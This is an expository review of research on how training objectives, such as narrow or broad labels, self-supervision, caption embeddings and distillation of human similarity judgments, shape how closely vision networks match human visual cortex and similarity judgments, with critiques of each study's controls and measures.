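The video also reflects the child's choices. She turns towards things that interest her, picks them up and brings them close, and adults often name what she is looking at. *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views* (2021) found that infants' views of the objects they attend to are more varied than their parents' views. A network trained on a child's recordings benefits from this behaviour without having to produce it. If the behaviour depends on innate preferences, such as newborns' attraction to face-like patterns, those preferences affect the network's training even though nobody built them into the network.

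Researchers can test how much gaze matters by changing where they crop the training images. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) used head-camera video and eye tracking from 38 pairs of toddlers and caregivers. Its training sets include crops that follow the toddlers' actual gaze, crops at random positions, and crops without eye movements. The paper concludes that toddlers' gaze helps networks learn about objects. But even the random crops come from cameras on the toddlers' heads, so they depend on where the toddlers turned and what they held.

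## Changing the training objective

A photograph of a terrier on a lawn can serve many training objectives. A network might have to classify the dog's breed, classify the picture only as showing something natural, or match the photograph to a cropped copy of itself. Each objective rewards the network for keeping some differences between images and lets it ignore others.

| Training objective | What the network has to tell apart | What it can ignore |
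|---|---|---|
| 1,000 narrow labels | Terriers from poodles | Pose, background, and the fact that a terrier is more like a poodle than a bus |
| Eight broad labels | Natural things from manufactured ones | Breed, and often species |
| Matching altered copies | This photograph from all others | Whatever the alterations change, such as colour |
| Matching images to captions | A dog on a lawn from a dog in a car | Details that captions leave out |
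| Human similarity judgments | Pairs that people find alike from pairs they don't | Differences that don't affect people's choices |

A network may still distinguish images that its objective lets it treat alike, as a by-product of learning something else. A fair comparison changes only the objective, so a network trained on labels should get the same cropped and recoloured images as a self-supervised one.

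### Labels compared with no labels

In 2014, *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* reported a tau-a of 0.24 between human inferior temporal cortex and a network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. The best model without such training reached 0.17. This gap made labels seem essential, but the labelled network also had a different architecture and far more training images than the other models.

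Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, changed the training objective but kept the architecture and images the same. Their self-supervised network saw five altered copies of each photograph and learned to move the copies' representations towards their average and away from those of the 4,096 most recent images. To test whether the network had learned categories, they predicted each photograph's label by a vote among the labels of its 200 nearest neighbours. The prediction was right for 37.3% of photographs, compared with 58.8% for a network trained on labels and 3.5% for an untrained one. The self-supervised network had therefore learned a good deal about categories without labels, because things of the same kind tend to look alike.

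Despite its lower accuracy, the self-supervised network matched human fMRI data about as well as the label-trained one. The label-trained networks matched significantly better in at most 4 of 60 comparisons, and in none after correcting for the number of tests. The choice of pictures affected the match much more than the training objective did. With eight things shown at five angles, the self-supervised networks explained 94% of the explainable variance in the later part of ventral visual cortex, and the label-trained ones explained 87%. With 72 inanimate objects, they explained 32% and 28%. Konkle and Alvarez refitted the networks' features to the brain data, so the similar results don't show that the two objectives weight those features alike.

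### Why narrow labels help recognition

*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) explains mathematically what a network may miss when its labels are broad. Suppose the network has to separate cats from dogs, and each animal comes in ten breeds. Ear shape separates the two animals and is visible in most pictures. Each breed's distinctive fur appears in only a tenth of the pictures of that animal.

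If the labels are just "cat" and "dog", the units that detect one breed's fur strengthen about ten times more slowly than those that detect ears. Once the network can classify the training pictures by ears alone, it learns little else, so it will fail on a close-up of fur. If the labels name breeds, fur is as common as ears within each class, and the network learns both. Hong and colleagues prove this for a two-layer convolutional network whose training pictures all show both kinds of feature. Real pictures are less uniform, so the effect is weaker in practice than in the proof.

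Their experiments partly support it. They trained networks on photographs of living things with labels of varying detail, then retrained them to sort the photographs into 11 broad groups. Errors fell as the number of classes in the first stage rose towards 1,000, then increased as the number rose further. Random classes did worst of the alternatives because nothing visible distinguished them.

The benefit of narrow labels also depends on the size of the network and its training set. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) compared training on two broad classes with training on the eight narrower classes they contain. Narrow labels improved accuracy on the broad task only when there were few training images. With many images, the network trained on narrow labels began to make errors even on its training set. Larger networks gained more from narrow labels, and smaller ones did better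 with broad labels.

Training on narrow labels penalizes a network equally for calling a terrier a bus and for calling it a poodle, so the objective doesn't directly reward placing terriers near poodles. People do place them close together, so broad labels might produce more human-like similarities even if they teach less detail.

### Training on eight classes

Yash Mehta and Michael Bonner tested this in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*. They made their labels in four steps:

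1. Run about 1.26 million ImageNet photographs through an already trained network, such as CLIP, and record its representation of each.
2. Find the main axes along which these representations vary, using principal component analysis.
3. Split the photographs at the median of the first axis to make two classes.
4. Split them at the median of the second axis to make four, and so on, so that n axes give 2ⁿ classes.

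A photograph above the median on the first axis, below it on the second and above it on the third has the code 101. CLIP's first axis separates natural things from manufactured ones, and its second runs from big cats to fruit on branches. Three axes give eight possible codes, and each of the eight resulting classes contained between about 94,000 and 221,000 photographs.

Mehta and Bonner then trained new networks from random weights to predict these labels, using 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 classes. The networks had five convolutional layers, like AlexNet. A comparison network learned the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes from the same photographs, with the same settings. The researchers trained each version three times.

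Under RSA, networks with as few as eight classes resembled the later visual cortex of both macaques and people at least as closely as the 1,000-class network did. Their advantage was larger for similarity judgments. The network with eight CLIP-derived classes agreed with the THINGS odd-one-out data better than every ready-made network in the comparison, including DINOv3 and CLIP itself. Mehta and Bonner didn't test whether its lead over the ready-made networks was statistically significant, and those networks differ from it in many ways. The comparison with the 1,000-class network is much better controlled.

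Even with 10,000 photographs, networks trained on broad labels agreed with people better than the 1,000-class network trained on about a million, although the labels for those 10,000 came from an analysis of the full collection. The general pattern held for ResNet-50, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, with one training run per condition.

A small number of classes isn't enough by itself. When the researchers made classes from raw pixels instead of a network's representations, the classes reflected things like brightness and colour layout. Networks trained on these classes matched later visual cortex less well than an untrained network did.

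### What the labels bring with them

An eight-class label carries at most three bits of information, compared with about ten for a choice among 1,000 classes. But even a one-bit label can reflect a lot of earlier learning. CLIP had already learned from captions before it was used to divide photographs into natural and manufactured things. The new network started from random weights, but its labels already specified which division to learn.

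Mehta and Bonner reply by testing labels that don't come from a trained network's representations. For one set, they sorted ImageNet's categories by whether a thing is natural or artificial, whether it fits in a hand, and whether it belongs indoors or outdoors. A network trained on the resulting eight classes did as well as the 1,000-class network in comparisons with human cortex and better on similarity judgments, though it fell slightly short of the network trained on CLIP-derived labels.

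Another set of networks learned broader categories, with each original category replaced by a more general one from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns from general to specific. These networks matched human similarity judgments better than the 1,000-class network did once they had at least 10 classes, but they matched cortex better only with 57. This weakens the claim that eight classes suffice, because the number needed evidently depends on which classes are used. The claim also rests on only one network per condition.

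Both replies show that the effect doesn't require CLIP, but they still depend on human knowledge. People wrote WordNet, and the researchers chose the three hand-made distinctions because earlier studies had found them in visual cortex. In their supplementary results, however, labels derived from DINOv3, which learned without human labels, did as well as 1,000-class training on the cortex comparison and, with at least eight classes, better on similarity judgments. So people don't have to supply the groups, but something has to find them first. Mehta and Bonner suggest that a young brain might have innate biases that pick out such groups, perhaps through signals from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, but their networks don't test this.

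### Does the measure favour broad groups?

The score on the THINGS data depends mostly on broad distinctions, because most pairs of concepts come from different broad groups, so a network can score well even if it arranges the concepts within each group badly. An early version of *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) also describes the THINGS choices as reflecting broad semantic structure.

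Mehta and Bonner's own results also support this. Even networks trained on two CLIP-derived classes beat the 1,000-class networks on similarity judgments. Chen and Bonner found that RSA scores barely change when a network keeps only a few shared dimensions, which suggests that the brain measure is similarly biased.

The eight-class network did better than the 1,000-class network for 82% of concepts and on average in all ten groups, but this doesn't settle the concern, because each concept's score depends on its similarity to every other concept. Only 205 of the 1,854 concepts are living things, so about 89% of the comparisons behind a gorilla's score are with concepts that aren't living things. The relevant test would use only pairs of animals, or only pairs of tools. It would also be useful to score a baseline matrix that represents each concept only by its broad class. If that baseline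 did as well as the trained network, the network's other features would add nothing to the score.

The result is still informative despite what the measure favors, because ordinary networks do lack broad structure that people have. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) presents Levels, a collection of human odd-one-out judgments that tests broad and fine distinctions separately. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels matched people's majority choice on 36% of the sets of three very different things, where guessing would give 33%, and on 46% of the sets of three things of the same kind. Broad labels may therefore supply structure that these networks lack.

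It is less clear what networks lose when they are trained on only a few broad classes. Training on eight classes doesn't directly reward a network for distinguishing a terrier from a poodle, and Hong and colleagues' theory predicts that it will learn rare features poorly. Mehta and Bonner accept that human vision needs far more than a handful of broad distinctions. Testing their networks on the fine-grained sets in Levels, or training a readout to tell breeds apart, would show how much is missing.

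One remedy is to teach broad distinctions first and narrow ones later, the order in which infants seem to acquire them. Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021), in *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, trained networks on broad labels and then on everyday ones such as "dog". Networks trained in this order predicted both fMRI responses and similarity judgments better than those trained on the other schedules they compared.

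### Objects made to look like animals

A broad label such as "animate" still doesn't determine how to classify unusual cases. A cuddly toy or a butterfly-shaped rattle is an object, but the later part of people's ventral visual cortex represents them more like animals. Standard networks group them with other objects. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* (Duyck, Costantino and colleagues, 2024) used this difference to test which kind of training produces the human grouping.

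They took an AlexNet already trained on ImageNet and retrained its last two layers on different tasks. The table gives the average distance between animal-shaped objects and the other two groups, scaled so that the average distance between any two pictures is 1.

| Further training | Distance to animals | Distance to ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| Animal-shaped objects count as animals | 0.53 | 1.47 |
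| Animal-shaped objects count as objects | 1.70 | 0.37 |
| Animate or inanimate, with no animal-shaped objects | 1.62 | 0.38 |
| Faces, bodies and objects | 1.52 | 0.38 |

Only the network trained to label these objects as animals grouped them as people do. Training to distinguish animate from inanimate things made the grouping less like people's. Duyck and colleagues also tried networks with a stronger shape bias, recurrent connections, more natural categories or training with language, but none of these produced the human grouping either.

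The network that learned the human grouping also best matched brain activity in the front part of ventral visual cortex. Its dissimilarities correlated at 0.18 with those measured there in 16 people, compared with 0.11 for the network that learned the opposite grouping and 0.08 for the original network. Further back, the differences between the networks weren't reliable.

This is weaker evidence than it may look. The retrained networks' final layer had only two units, and two patterns of two numbers each can only correlate at 1 or −1. Comparing 0.18 with 0.11 therefore means comparing two ways of sorting 27 pictures into two groups, and the researchers already knew which grouping the brain data supported. The failures are more informative, because they show that several plausible general biases didn't produce that grouping in this network. But the researchers retrained only the last two layers,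 so the same tasks might still work if the network learned them from the start.

Duyck and colleagues suggest that people learn the grouping in childhood because others treat toy animals as animals. That could be true, but the experiment shows only that such training is enough to produce the grouping in a network. A comparison with children who had seen few toy animals would test the suggestion more directly.

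### Learning from captions

Captions describe what things are, what they are doing and where they are. In *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) tested how well this information matches activity in visual cortex. They gave people's captions for the pictures in the Natural Scenes Dataset to MPNet, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. MPNet processed only the captions, but similarities between its embeddings matched similarities between brain responses to the pictures across much of higher visual cortex.

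Full captions matched higher visual areas better than lists of the objects in each picture, or the captions' nouns or verbs alone. They also matched them better than an average of separate word embeddings, so processing the words together helped. Grammar seems to have contributed little, because the embeddings of scrambled captions correlated at 0.91 with the originals.

Doerig and colleagues trained convolutional networks with recurrent connections to predict a picture's caption embedding. They trained control networks, with the same architecture and the same ten sets of initial weights, to list the objects in the same pictures. The caption-trained networks matched higher visual areas better than the controls did. A readout could recover the objects about as well from the caption-trained networks as from the controls, but it recovered the caption embeddings less well from the controls. The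 caption-trained networks learned from only 48,000 pictures, yet they matched the ventral region better than 13 other networks, some of which had learned from hundreds of millions.

This is good evidence that the objective matters, since the controls differed in nothing else, but weaker evidence that language in particular matters. A caption embedding contains much more information about a scene than a list of objects does, and an equally detailed visual target might work just as well. The count of 48,000 pictures excludes the enormous amount of text used to train MPNet. The version used had also been trained to give similar embeddings to different captions of the same picture, partly using the collection that supplied the brain study's pictures. People in the scanner had to remember what they had seen, so they may have described the scenes to themselves.

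*What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues, 2026) compared captions by online workers with captions by five AI models, embedding each set with five language models trained only on text. In encoding models, the workers' captions did worst overall. They averaged 11 words, while the three best sets averaged 28 to 37. Averaging the embeddings of five workers' captions for each picture largely closed the gap in performance, which suggests that a single short caption is a noisy description.

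The choice of language model mattered more consistently. Models trained to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings did better than models trained to predict the next word. Layers past the middle of the network matched best, except in brain areas that respond to places, where similarity structure matched the late layers best. Some caption embeddings also agreed with people's arrangement of 100 pictures by similarity better than any of the vision networks tested. These results suggest that the match depends on the meaning of the whole description. But under RSA, both captions and vision networks accounted for less than half of the explainable variance in the brain data.

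These results don't show that visual cortex uses language. Mehta and Bonner's broad classes also produced a good match to the cortex of macaques, which have no language. Captions may match the human brain because people mention distinctions that their visual systems already make. Captions from an AI model add another complication, because the model generates the words after processing the picture.

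Three-bit labels and detailed captions can both improve on ordinary labels, possibly because both put related scenes together. Ordinary labels are separate categories, in which a cat is no closer to a dog than to a train. No experiment here compares the two objectives directly. A researcher could do so by splitting caption embeddings into eight classes, then training one network on the classes and an otherwise identical one on the full embeddings.

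### Training on human judgments

The most direct way to give a network human-like similarities is to train it on people's judgments. The difficulty is that the THINGS odd-one-out choices cover only one picture of each object. Muttenthaler and colleagues used these choices to train a teacher network, which then produced judgments for a much larger set:

1. Take the image-and-text network SigLIP and fit a linear transformation that makes its representations predict both people's choices and how divided people are.
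2. Use the transformed representations to sort ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters.
3. Draw 10 million sets of three photographs, two from one cluster and one from another.
4. Have the teacher estimate, for each set, how likely people would be to find each pair the most similar.
5. Fine-tune other networks, the students, to give the same probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

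For three pictures i, j and k, the probability that i and j are the most similar pair is

P(i, j) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)]

where S is the similarity between two representations. If the three similarities are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The student therefore learns that the second pair is a reasonable choice and the third a poor one, which a single right answer wouldn't show. For the student, the formula divides each similarity by 100 first.

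The transformation raised the teacher's accuracy on the original odd-one-out task from 44.2% to 61.7%, close to the noise ceiling of 66.7%. The table gives the students' scores on Levels, which used new pictures and 473 new participants. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Three pictures from | Before | After | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
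| One category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two categories | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The largest gains were in broad distinctions. An ordinary vision transformer represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruit, probably because their colours, textures and backgrounds are alike. After fine-tuning, lizards were closer to other animals. The students scored above the human figure on two of the three tests because they had learned what people tend to choose, while a single person's answers also reflect quirks.

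Fine distinctions also improved, although the original human choices mostly concern broad ones. So a network can gain human-like broad structure without losing detail. The penalty for moving far from the original weights may help, because it preserves much of what the student had already learned.

With one labelled example per class, the students' accuracy rose in 32 of 40 tests, and DINOv2's accuracy on photographs of pets rose 2.7-fold. Accuracy also rose when test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, such as other kinds of animal within the same broad class. On photographs that networks, but not people, often misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

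Some of this gain could come from copying a strong teacher rather than from human judgments. Researchers could check by training students on the same sets of pictures, using SigLIP's similarities from before they were fitted to human data. Muttenthaler and colleagues also point out that people make mistakes and differ across individuals and cultures, so matching human judgments perfectly isn't always desirable.

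### Installing similarities or finding their cause

Muttenthaler and colleagues trained their student networks to match human similarity judgments, so the networks' judgments resemble people's. This is useful for building networks that behave that way, but it doesn't reveal which inductive bias leads people to those judgments, because the same procedure could have produced quite different ones. Duyck and colleagues trained networks to produce both the human grouping of animal-shaped objects and the opposite grouping.

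Mehta and Bonner's networks come closer to an explanation because they were never trained on similarity judgments. If broad labels alone lead to human-like similarities, something that plays the same role could be a cause in people. Labels taken from CLIP partly install those similarities, so the evidence would be much stronger if the labels were ones a learner could find for itself in ordinary visual experience.

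A reader can therefore ask whether any human judgments, captions or category names entered the training, and how. Tests far from the training target also help. Better one-shot learning is more interesting than better agreement on the odd-one-out task, because nobody trained the students for one-shot learning.

Installed similarities are still a useful research benchmark because they show how human-like an architecture's representations can become. If another objective falls short of that benchmark, the architecture probably isn't what prevents a better match. But fine-tuned networks, like networks refitted to human data, are unsuitable for comparing the original networks' biases, because fine-tuning made the students' representations much more like one another.

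### More labels for the same task

Researchers can also keep the labels the same and change how many examples are labeled. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, did this with 24 children aged five to seven and with the convolutional network ResNet-18. Each learner saw six pairs of invented objects, with labels such as "modi" for one, three or all six pairs. Shape, surface pattern or size defined the category. The learners then had to pick out new members of the category.

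In some conditions, the pairs made the relevant feature easy to find, for example by showing two objects that differed only in size. The table gives the scores in these conditions. The network's scores are averages over 20 training runs.

| Category defined by | Children, 1 label | Children, 6 labels | Network, 1 label | Network, 6 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
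| Pattern | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Size | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Overall, size was hardest for the children and shape was hardest for the network. Extra labels helped the network but didn't reliably help the children. When the pairs made the relevant feature harder to find, children still did well with shape, while the network stayed at about 0.60 even with six labels. More supervision improved the network's answers without giving it the children's preference for shape.

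The two tasks weren't fully equivalent. For an unlabelled pair, the children heard only "Look at these!", while the network's training included whether the two objects belonged to the same category. The children's score counted how many of the six true members they found, so a child who accepted everything would have scored 1.00. The network's score also counted wrong acceptances. The children also had years of experience seeing and naming things. A closer comparison would score both the same way, withhold the category information about unlabelled pairs from the network, and start it from weights already trained on broad labels or on a child's video. If shape then became the easiest feature to learn from one label, earlier experience of this kind would be a plausible source of the children's preference for shape.
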